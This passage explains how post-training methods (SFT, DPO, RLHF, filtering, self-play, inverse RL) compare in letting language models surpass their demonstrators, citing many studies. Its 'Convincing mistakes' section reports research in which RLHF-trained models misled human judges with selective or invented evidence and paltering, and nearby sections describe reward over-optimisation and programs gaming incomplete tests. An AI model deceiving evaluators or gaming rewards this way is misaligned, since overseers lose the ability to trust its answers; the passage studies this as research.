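For a controlled test, the researchers used the number of bold headings in an answer as the measure of its quality. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 headings per answer on average. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on answers with nine headings raised the average to 24.6. The other runs used answers with two or three headings, fewer than the model already wrote.

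| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 3 | 4.4 |
| DPO, preferring 3 to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, with 3 in both answers | 6.1 |
| DPO, preferring 2 to 3 | 1.1 |

SFT on answers with three headings reduced the number of headings the model used, bringing it closer to three. DPO trained the model to go in the direction in which the preferred answers differed from the rejected ones, and it went far past the examples, eventually turning almost every word into a heading.

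With ordinary answers, the effect was in the same direction but much smaller. Geng and colleagues took a public set of comparisons and removed the answers by models as strong as the Llama 3 models they planned to train. Before this training, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks. SFT on the preferred answers lowered its average to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5. In another test, they trained the same original model to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, and its average rose to 64.3. SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and training it to prefer the smaller model's answers lowered it to 63.2.

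Geng's team then tried this on the open model Tülu 3. Its developers had produced preference data by sampling answers from strong models and having GPT-4o grade them. The grading cost around $10,000. Geng's team replaced this data with pairs of answers, one from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and one from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and always marked the larger model's answer as preferred. They report that the resulting model matched Tülu 3 on 11 benchmarks.

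The answers in these pairs were ranked by the size of the model that wrote them, without grading by a human or model. This ranking was wrong for some pairs but right on average. The experiments are good evidence that a model can learn from answers worse than its own. They don't test whether it can surpass the best human demonstrators, because the models being trained started out better than the models that wrote their training answers.

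### The judge as a limit

The headings experiment also shows the danger of optimizing a measure of quality too far. A model that writes 81 headings per answer does extremely well by the researchers' definition of quality, but people wouldn't want to read its answers.

A reward model is a more sensible measure, but it also makes mistakes, and choosing the highest-scoring answer favors answers that it overrates. Suppose the earlier model, which writes an exceptional answer 5% of the time, also includes something in one in a hundred of its ordinary answers that causes the reward model to score them above even the exceptional ones.

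| Answers sampled | Exceptional answer chosen, perfect judge | Exceptional answer chosen, fallible judge |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19% | 18% |
| 16 | 56% | 48% |
| 64 | 96% | 52% |
| 256 | almost 100% | 9% |

The judge's weakness hardly matters with few samples, but 256 samples almost certainly include a misleading answer that the judge will pick, a problem researchers call over-optimisation.

Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models against an early version of their reward model, with weaker and weaker penalties for drifting from the supervised model. As the penalty weakened, people liked the summaries more at first and then less, although the reward model predicted that they would keep improving. At the weakest penalties, higher scores went with summaries that people liked less. Besides preserving what the model learned from demonstrations, the penalty therefore keeps its answers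 close to the kind that the reward model has learned to score.

Some of a reward model's mistakes are systematic. The same team had people make small edits that improved summaries. When an edit also made the summary shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. The model had learned to overvalue length, and RLHF against such a model tends to produce longer answers whether or not they are better.

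People who judge answers have weaknesses too. The judges in *WebGPT* decided whether a reliable source or common knowledge supported each claim, without doing their own research. This is quicker and more consistent than finding out whether the claim is true, but Nakano and colleagues warn that it encourages a model to pick sources that judges will find convincing. When asked whether dreaming of something and wishing for it will bring success, their best model answered that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought."

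#### Convincing mistakes

The judges impose a different kind of limit if training teaches a model to hide its mistakes from them. When people notice that an over-optimised summary is bad, the developer can stop training earlier. But if people can't tell that an answer is wrong, their approval will rise along with the reward.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that this happens in ordinary training. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. People judged the model's output from before and after RLHF, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

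Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward, while the share of correct answers barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training with a reward model built for the task, judges accepted its answer 41% of the time before training and 65% after. The judges' overall error rate rose from 43% to 59%, which is worse than random guessing. Judges reported that the trained model supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

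The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which few people could read in three minutes, so the judges had to rely heavily on the model's argument. That makes the test severe, though real annotators also work under time pressure.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raised more serious doubts in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, after examining the code and the experiments. They concluded that major bugs may explain much of the evidence, because the bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. They haven't published corrected versions of all the experiments, and they don't dispute the general point that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The figures from Wen's team are therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models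 more misleading.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a separate experiment whose results are consistent with the original paper's. It compared a model before and after RLHF on the Marketplace benchmark. After training, more than 80% of the model's responses got the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. Four kinds of misleading language also became more common, including claims without evidence and paltering (using true statements to create a false impression). This suggests that training can make a model's responses more satisfying but less honest. It doesn't show how often this happens in commercial chatbots, whose developers don't train for satisfaction alone.

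Training on preferences can take a model past its annotators' level on tasks where they can still tell a better answer from a worse one. Once they can't, further training increases whatever still affects their choices, such as length, confidence or flattery.

### Less varied answers

RLHF also narrows the range of what a model writes. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts at temperature 1. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike than the supervised model's, both in wording and in meaning, which was measured by a sentence-comparison program. A third measure, which counts how often the sentences contradict or imply each other, showed no clear difference. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike.

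Early tests on general instructions showed no meaningful difference in variety. The researchers suspect that their measures don't suit long answers, so these tests don't show that longer writing keeps its variety.

The formula predicts some narrowing, since raising the probability of high-scoring answers lowers that of the others. It also predicts that a stronger penalty will preserve more of the supervised model's variety. Kirk and colleagues found that a stronger penalty instead made the summaries worse and less varied, so actual training evidently doesn't reach the predicted result.

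The loss of variety matters most in tasks like fiction, where a reader may want twelve different openings rather than the judge's favourite repeated twelve times. It can also limit further improvement, because best-of-n sampling works only if the samples differ. In *WebGPT*, adding reinforcement learning to best-of-n brought little benefit, and Nakano and colleagues give this loss as one likely reason.

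In return, the RLHF models wrote better answers than the supervised models on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of prompt, as judged by GPT-4. Their quality also dropped less on the least familiar prompts, which contained several instructions that built on each other. Best-of-16 sampling, which also uses a reward model, beat RLHF on summaries but lost to it on instructions.

### Rewards that a program can check

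In mathematics and programming, developers can replace human judges with a program that checks the answer. DeepSeek used this approach in January 2025 to train R1-Zero without demonstrations. It started from a pretrained model and rewarded it for correct final answers and for following a required format. The model solved 71.0% of problems from the 2024 AIME competition on the first attempt, up from 15.6%. Its working was hard to read and mixed languages, and DeepSeek added some demonstrations when it trained the main R1 model.

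R1-Zero had no annotators whose skill could have limited it, though its pretraining data included many people's solutions. Its reward also didn't favor longer or more confident answers. But a check can still be incomplete. In the programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for a problem, although a correct program had to pass every test, 34 on average. A model can earn that reward with a program that fails on harder inputs.

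Researchers disagree about whether such training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably, an effect they call sharpening. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that the effect is sharpening. The models they tested solved more problems on the first attempt after reinforcement learning, but with enough attempts per problem, the original models solved as many or more. Later that year, researchers at Nvidia reported that longer training on a wider range of tasks produced solutions the original model hadn't found in any of its attempts.

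Researchers still disagree about whether training creates abilities or sharpens existing ones, partly because they disagree about how many attempts are enough to show that the original model lacks an ability. For example, the original model writes the answer that needs three unusual choices once in 8,000 attempts, and training can raise that rate to 41%. A researcher who gives the original model 256 attempts has a 3% chance of seeing the answer, and will probably conclude that training created the ability. With 100,000 attempts, the answer is almost certain to appear, and the same training seems only to have made it more likely. Either way, a user who asks once is far more likely to get the answer after training.

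## Does the limit come from the training loss or from the data?

Until the fourth RLHF version of Llama 2, Meta trained the model with only the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss and no reinforcement learning algorithm. In this method, called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best one, and Meta fine-tuned the model on that answer as if it were a demonstration. So the early gains that Touvron and colleagues credit to RLHF came from supervised training on selected samples, and the supervised loss can't be the whole reason for any limit. Researchers can separate the two possible causes by changing only the data or only the loss.

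### The same loss with different data

In the earlier example, annotators A, B and C wrote 300 demonstrations, of which 210 were good. Suppose a reviewer keeps 90% of the good answers and 30% of the bad ones. That leaves 189 good answers and 27 bad ones, so a model that imitated the filtered dataset exactly would answer well 87.5% of the time instead of 70%. If the reviewer had kept answers at random, the figure would have stayed at about 70%. The improvement comes from the reviewer's knowledge of which answers are good, which the reviewer adds to the dataset by choosing what to remove.

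In general, if a share $q$ of the answers is good, and the reviewer keeps a share $a$ of the good ones and $b$ of the bad ones, the share of good answers afterwards is

$$q' = \frac{qa}{qa + (1-q)b}$$

A developer can go further by sampling new answers from the trained model, filtering them and training again. Each round multiplies the odds of a good answer by $a/b$, which is 3 here. The model passes A's 90% in the second round, although A wrote some of the original demonstrations and the training loss function stayed the same. This assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are random. If instead a third of the bad answers fool the reviewer as often as good ones pass, and the reviewer catches all the others, the first round still keeps 30% of the bad answers. But all the bad answers that remain are of the kind that passes as often as good ones, so later rounds don't improve the odds.

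| Rounds of filtering | Good answers, random mistakes | Good answers, same answers always fool the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 2 | 95.5% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 98.4% | 87.5% |

After one round, the two reviewers look equally good. The second reviewer then becomes the limit, as a flawed reward model does in RLHF.

#### Selection as a form of reinforcement learning

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, argue that filtering followed by SFT already approximates reinforcement learning. Let $R(y)$ be 1 for a good answer and 0 for any other, let $\mu$ be the distribution the answers came from before filtering, and let $p$ be the model. Because $u \ge 1 + \log u$ for any positive $u$, the model's success rate satisfies

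$$\sum_y p(y \mid x)R(y) \;\ge\; \sum_y \mu(y \mid x)R(y)\left(1 + \log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\right)$$

Only $\log p$ on the right-hand side depends on the model, and it counts only for answers that passed the filter. Lowering the SFT loss on those answers therefore raises a lower bound on the success rate.

If 70% of the original answers are good and the filter is perfect, the model's success rate and its guaranteed floor both start at 0.70. When the model has learned to give only the good answers, its success rate is 1 and the floor is 0.95. If only 5% of the original answers were good, the same model would still have a success rate of 1, but the floor would be 0.20, so the guarantee is weak when good answers are rare. Qin and Springenberg propose a version of SFT that reweights the examples to tighten the bound. They report that it is competitive with more advanced reinforcement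 learning algorithms and scores 66.7% on the 2024 AIME problems.

SFT and RLHF have the same target if the developer samples answers from the starting model and keeps each one with a probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. The kept answers follow $p^*$, RLHF's target distribution, so SFT on them has its lowest loss at $p^*$. For the model that writes an exceptional answer 5% of the time, with a score gap of 1 and a $\beta$ of 0.1, the developer would keep all 1,000 exceptional answers in 20,000 samples and about one of the 19,000 ordinary ones. After SFT on the kept answers, the model would give the exceptional answer 99.9% of the time, the same as with RLHF.

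The methods still differ in practice. Filtering discards bad answers, although a model could also learn from being trained to avoid them. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that training without negative examples rewards the model for staying close to the source of its data, which limits how much it can improve before the developer has to sample again. *Agent Q* (2024), which trains web-browsing agents, reports that filtering followed by SFT tends to do worse than standard reinforcement learning on text, particularly in reasoning.

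Many developers now use both. According to the survey *Deep Research* (2025), builders of research agents mostly get their demonstrations either from stronger models or by repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own output. *CUA-Master* (2026) describes an agent that operates a computer. Its developers run several rounds of SFT on verified task records, each time restarting from the same base model with a larger dataset. They then use reinforcement learning to get past what they call a "capability plateau".

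#### Summaries revised after feedback

A developer can have bad answers improved instead of discarding them. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) had InstructGPT summarise 100 Reddit posts and wrote comments on what was wrong with each summary. InstructGPT then produced 20 revisions of each summary, and a text-matching program picked the revision closest in meaning to the comment. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 on the first drafts and another on the chosen revisions. Judges compared the summaries from every stage with the ones Reddit users had written for their own posts, and a tie counted as half a win.

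| Source of the training summaries | Win rate of those summaries | Win rate of GPT-3 trained on them |
|---|---|---|
| First drafts | 39% ± 3 | 44% ± 5 |
| Revisions | 54% ± 4 | 51% ± 5 |

Each model did about as well as the summaries it had learned from, as the averaging argument predicts. The margins are standard errors, so the 7-point gap between the two models could easily be chance. When judges compared the two models directly, they preferred the one trained on revisions 57% of the time, again with a margin of 5 points. No person wrote any of the training summaries, but the revisions contained information from people about what a good summary needs.

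A year later, the same group ran a larger study, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023). Experienced annotators commented on draft summaries of 5,000 posts and wrote an ideal summary of each. Their summaries beat the Reddit users' in 72% of comparisons. An instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 wrote each draft and five revisions, then chose the best revision. The researchers then trained the base GPT-3 on each set of summaries and compared the resulting models' summaries of new posts with annotators' summaries.

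| Model | Preferred to the annotators' summaries |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 trained on revisions | 31.3% ± 1.7 |
| GPT-3 trained on annotators' summaries | 28.9% ± 1.7 |
| GPT-3 trained on first drafts | 27.3% ± 1.7 |
| Instruction-tuned model that wrote the drafts | 22.5% ± 1.6 |

The revisions made slightly better demonstrations than the annotators' summaries, although judges generally preferred the summaries. The summaries also covered the most important point in the feedback 74% of the time, compared with 57% for the revisions.

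The 2.4-point difference is only about one standard error, so it could be due to chance, though the order was the same with 100, 1,000 and 5,000 examples. Poor training settings are unlikely to explain it, because the researchers tuned the settings on the human summaries. They suggest that the revisions were easier to imitate. The revisions were more predictable to GPT-3 than the human summaries even before it was trained on either. After training, the model trained on revisions had a lower loss on new revisions than the model trained on human summaries had on new human summaries. A single model wrote all the revisions, whereas many annotators with different styles wrote the human summaries.

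Training on the revisions nevertheless moved GPT-3 further from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence. The researchers had expected the opposite, and they suggest that the larger change may explain part of the gain. The loss can be low even when the change is large, because the loss depends partly on how varied the answers are. Answers in a narrow style can be easy to predict, but a model may still have to change a lot to write only in that style.

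The study also shows that the demonstrators' level did little to limit the model here. The model trained on the annotators' summaries beat them only 29% of the time. It was so far below its demonstrators that even better ones might not have helped it much. Selecting summaries with a reward model closed the gap. When the researchers sampled 64 summaries from the model trained on revisions and used a reward model to select one, the selected summaries won 50.8% of comparisons with the annotators' summaries in a separate evaluation.

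GPT-3 trained on first drafts also scored slightly higher than the model that wrote them, 27.3% to 22.5%. The pattern was the same in the 2022 study, 44% to 35%. Neither gap is much larger than chance could produce, but denoising would explain both.

#### A stronger teacher instead of feedback

*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on whether better demonstrations can replace preference learning. At the time, developers trained many open models in two stages. They first fine-tuned the model on answers from GPT-3.5, then had the stronger GPT-4 compare pairs of answers and trained the model on its preferences. The second stage brought large gains, which developers took as evidence for learning from feedback. But they used GPT-4 only in that stage, so the gains could also have come from having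 a stronger model as the teacher.

Sharma and colleagues separated the two using about 46,000 prompts and several base models. For the two-stage process, they used 10% of the prompts for SFT and the rest for DPO. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same base models on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. GPT-4 then judged each trained model's answers to 805 new prompts against those of an older OpenAI model.

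When the first stage used GPT-3.5's answers, training on GPT-4's feedback in the second stage raised most models' win rates by over 10 percentage points. But SFT on GPT-4's answers did as well or better for every base model. When the first stage used GPT-4's answers instead, the feedback added little or nothing beyond SFT on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. The pattern was the same with Claude as teacher, critic and judge. For Mistral 7B, DPO with GPT-4's feedback gained 14.4 points over the supervised model it started from, while SFT on GPT-4's answers gained roughly 20. A conventional reinforcement learning algorithm gained at most 3.4, possibly because the researchers had limited computing power for it.

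The judge might have favoured the models trained on GPT-4's answers if it prefers text like its own. But the feedback-trained models also had an advantage, because they had learned from the same judge's preferences, with the same instructions for comparing answers.

Sharma and colleagues explain the result with a simulation in which 100 possible answers are ranked from worst to best. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th place and the student's around the 40th. SFT on 500,000 of the teacher's answers brings a model up to the teacher's level. Training on comparisons of 500,000 pairs of the student's answers improves a model but leaves it well below the teacher, because the pairs contain almost no excellent answers. In the simulation, feedback could overtake imitation if the student sometimes wrote answers above the 80th place.

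The base model matters too, and giving a weak one better samples to compare didn't make up for the weakness. Llama 7B gained little from GPT-4's feedback, so the researchers trained it on comparisons of Mistral 7B's answers and trained Mistral on comparisons of Llama's. Llama's win rate was 45.0% when it trained on comparisons of its own answers and 47.6% when it trained on comparisons of Mistral's answers. Mistral's win rate was 71.1% with its own answers and 68.5% with Llama's.

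#### Comparisons that began with weak demonstrations

If the demonstrations are poor, an experiment that adds preference learning can't show whether better demonstrations would have improved the model as much. This applies to Stiennon and colleagues' work on Reddit posts, where the supervised models learned from users' own summaries. Scheurer and colleagues' larger study allows a rough estimate of what better demonstrations could have achieved. The annotators' summaries beat the users' 72% of the time, and GPT-3 trained on the annotators' summaries beat the annotators' 28.9% of the time. If we again assume that all summaries can be placed on one scale of quality, that model would beat the users' summaries about 51% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues' best supervised model beat them 43% of the time, and their RLHF models did so between 61% and about 70% of the time.

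By this estimate, better demonstrations would have closed part of the gap but not most of it. The estimate is rough because the two projects used different models, sampling settings and judges.

Sharma and colleagues warn against concluding that SFT can replace human feedback. A language model can write an excellent answer as easily as a mediocre one, and comparing two answers may take it more computation than writing one, because it has to read both. But annotators who write thousands of answers may lack the incentive or the knowledge to make each one detailed. GPT-4 wrote its demonstrations as well as it could, while people may write worse answers than the ones they would choose if they saw them.

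GPT-4's answers were also available only because another developer had already trained GPT-4. The developer of the strongest model has no stronger teacher to copy, but it can still use selection and revision, which can improve a model's own samples.

### The same demonstrations with a different loss

Several methods are meant to get more out of a fixed set of demonstrations. They use no human preferences, stronger model or program that checks answers, so any gain must come from the way the model learns.

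#### Self-play

Chen and colleagues introduced self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN, in 2024. It begins with a model that has already been through SFT:

1. The model writes its own answer to each prompt in the demonstration set.
2. A loss much like DPO's trains the model to prefer the demonstration to its own answer.
3. The model writes new answers, and the process repeats.

Unlike SFT, SPIN uses the model's current answer to each prompt as a negative example. But it assumes that the demonstration is always the better answer. Suppose demonstrations contain five headings on average and the model writes two. Training then favours more headings, and the model may overshoot to nine, as models did in the delta learning experiments. In the next round, training favours five over nine, which brings the number back down. Once the model's answers follow the same distribution as the demonstrations, any given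 answer is equally likely to be preferred or rejected, so the comparisons no longer teach the model anything. SPIN therefore has the same target as SFT, although it may get closer to it.

#### Rewards inferred from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain the demonstrations, then trains a model to earn that reward. In the standard version, the process converges when the model takes each action as often as the demonstrator does in each situation. SFT aims to copy the same distribution. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves that for text generation, SFT is a special case of one such method.

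Their proof also gives a reward for each token. If $p_{\text{SFT}}$ is the model after SFT, $r$ is the reward that explains the demonstrations and $V(s)$ is the value of having reached the partial answer $s$, then

$$\log p_{\text{SFT}}(y_t \mid s_t) = r(s_t, y_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

When these terms are added up over a whole answer, the values of the intermediate steps cancel, leaving the total reward minus the value of the starting point. The starting point's value is the same for every answer to a prompt, so the answer with the highest reward is the one to which the SFT model assigns the highest probability. Maximising this reward without a penalty could remove scattered mistakes, as a low temperature does.

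In practice, log-probabilities are never positive, so each extra token tends to lower the total, and a model trained on them learns to write short answers. To avoid this, the researchers subtract the log-probability given by $p_{\text{half}}$, a copy of the model saved halfway through SFT:

$$\hat r(s_t, y_t) = \log p_{\text{SFT}}(y_t \mid s_t) - \log p_{\text{half}}(y_t \mid s_t)$$

This method rewards whatever became more probable in the second half of training. In one example, an employee earns $10 an hour for 40 hours and 1.2 times that rate for five more, which comes to $460. Changing the multiplier in a correct solution from 1.2 to 2.2 made the reward drop at the wrong digit.

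The method pushes the model further in the direction SFT was already moving it. Suppose a way of answering had a probability of 40% halfway through SFT and 60% at the end. With a drift penalty of strength $\beta$, the formula for $p^*$ multiplies its final odds by $2.25^{1/\beta}$, which raises its probability to 77% if $\beta$ is 1 and 88% if $\beta$ is 0.5. This helps if SFT was moving towards good answers, but the method would amplify a mistake just as readily because it doesn't check quality.

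Li, Vu and colleagues compared their method with SFT, SPIN and a related method called GSIL, which also trains on a mixture of demonstrations and the model's own answers. All of them used the same 100,000 demonstrations, which mostly came from other language models. With GPT-4o as judge, the win rates against the SFT model on a set of general instructions, AlpacaEval, were:

| Base model | SPIN | GSIL | Rewards from SFT |
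|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.2% | 58.1% | 60.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55.5% | 56.2% | 57.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 58.3% | 59.2% | 61.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.6% | 60.3% | 66.7% |

Two other sets of prompts gave similar results. All three methods beat SFT for every base model, so the loss affects how much a model gets from the same demonstrations. But without the halfway copy, the new method did no better than SFT on most tests and often did worse. When the researchers gave the reward only at the end of each answer, Mistral 7B fell slightly below its SFT version.

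Less random sampling does not fully explain the improvement. If it did, the new models' advantage should have been largest at temperature 1, where an SFT model makes the most random mistakes, but it was slightly smaller there than at the lower temperature used for the main results. Some of the gain may instead come from completing unfinished SFT, since continuing in the direction of the second half of training resembles training for longer.

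#### Better than SFT, but better than the demonstrators?

*Beyond Imitation* doesn't compare any of its models with the demonstrators. If quality is measured on a single scale, a model that beats its SFT version 60.6% of the time matches the demonstrators only if the SFT version wins at least 39.4% of comparisons with them. For the highest win rate in the study, 66.8%, the SFT version would need to win at least 33.2%. The models had between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and many of the demonstrators were probably much larger, so it isn't safe to assume that the SFT versions were that close to the demonstrators.

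There is better evidence that models trained with ordinary SFT loss can surpass their demonstrators. The ChessFormers used this loss and, with the help of a low sampling temperature, beat the best players in their training data. The new losses might also let models surpass their demonstrators, but these results don't show it.

One change to the loss gives it a different target. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Generalization of SFT* that SFT contains a hidden reward that makes models generalise badly. Their remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning, multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model currently gives that token. In the sentence about serendipity, SFT pushes up the score of "Tom" (2%) about 20 times as hard as the score of "of" (95%). Dynamic Fine-Tuning pushes up "Tom" less than half as hard as "of".

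If the multiplier counts as a fixed weight at each step, the new loss maximises the average probability of the demonstrators' tokens instead of the average log-probability. When 60% of demonstrators begin with "Yes" and 40% with "No", a model that gives "Yes" a probability of $p$ has an average of

$$0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2p$$

which is highest when $p$ is 1. The ideal result is therefore the demonstrators' most common choice and not a copy of the mixture. This puts the vote into the training itself, with the same strengths and weaknesses as sampling at temperature 0. *On the Generalization of SFT* reports better results than standard SFT on several difficult tests. To show that the loss does more than remove random mistakes, the SFT model would also have to sample at a low temperature.

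### Naming the source of the demonstrations

Li and Liu (2026) argue in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that a comparison between SFT and reinforcement learning is "ill-defined" unless it specifies where the demonstrations came from. The SFT loss raises the probability of whatever is in the dataset, which may be an annotator's first attempt, a stronger model's answer or the best of a thousand samples. So we can infer little about what a method can achieve from the fact that it is called "imitation".

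They apply the formula for $p^*$ to both methods, with the pretrained model $p_0$ as the starting point. In place of the reward they put minus an "energy" $E(x,y)$, a term borrowed from physics, which is low for answers the training favours. For reinforcement learning, the energy is just minus the reward. For SFT, it is

$$E_{\text{SFT}}(x,y) = -\beta \log \frac{p_{\text{demo}}(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}$$

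where $p_{\text{demo}}$ is the distribution of demonstrations. If demonstrators give some answer 60% of the time and the pretrained model gives it 5% of the time, then with $\beta$ at 1, training on the demonstrations is equivalent to giving that answer a reward of $\log 12$, or about 2.5. Any set of demonstrations therefore corresponds to a reward, as long as the model could already produce the answers. If $p_0$ is zero for a demonstrated answer, the energy is infinite and the formula no longer applies.

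Because language models give every text some probability, Li and Liu use a practical standard instead of a strict zero. A model's "accessible support" is what it can produce with a realistic number of samples and amount of search. Training that makes such behaviour more reliable is elicitation, and training that brings new behaviour within reach is creation. They distinguish four situations:

| Target behaviour | What training has to do |
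|---|---|
| The model already produces it regularly | Make it consistent, by SFT or by rewards |
| It appears only in many samples | Find the rare successes and make them common |
| It needs a chain of unlikely steps | Use search, tools or rewards for intermediate steps |
| It is out of reach altogether | Supply new information or more pretraining |

When successes are rare, reinforcement learning can easily beat SFT on ordinary demonstrations that don't include any. Li and Liu say a fairer comparison is with SFT on samples selected by the same reward or check. Otherwise, reinforcement learning has access to good answers that are missing from the SFT data.

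This argument has no experiments of its own, but Sharma and colleagues' results fit it well. Preference learning looked far better than SFT when GPT-3.5 wrote the demonstrations and about the same or worse when GPT-4 wrote them, so whether feedback beat SFT depended on the teacher. Meta's early versions of Llama 2 also fit, since training with the same loss that supposedly capped the model continued to improve it once the data changed.

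In Scheurer and colleagues' larger study, the annotators wrote better summaries than the revising model, but their summaries made slightly worse demonstrations. So what a student gains depends on more than the source of its demonstrations. It also depends on how well the student can copy that source, as the success of on-policy distillation with a well-matched teacher suggests. Li and Liu allow for something like this when they say that the process of optimisation matters, but their formula describes where training would end up, not how close a real model gets.

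In *Beyond Imitation*, the source is known and fixed, so the comparison is well defined, and the loss still made a difference of 5 to 17 percentage points over an even split. *Agent Q* reports that filtered SFT tends to lose to reinforcement learning, which is close to the comparison that Li and Liu recommend. If this holds when both methods get the same samples and the same checks, selection doesn't explain all of reinforcement learning's advantage, and the use of bad answers as negative examples is a likely reason for the rest.

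The boundary between elicitation and creation is also less firm than the four situations suggest. Li and Liu acknowledge that it depends on the sampling budget and that there is no single correct way to measure accessible support. A developer who draws enough samples to find an answer that appears once in 8,000 attempts could add copies of it to a dataset and teach the model to write it using only the SFT loss.
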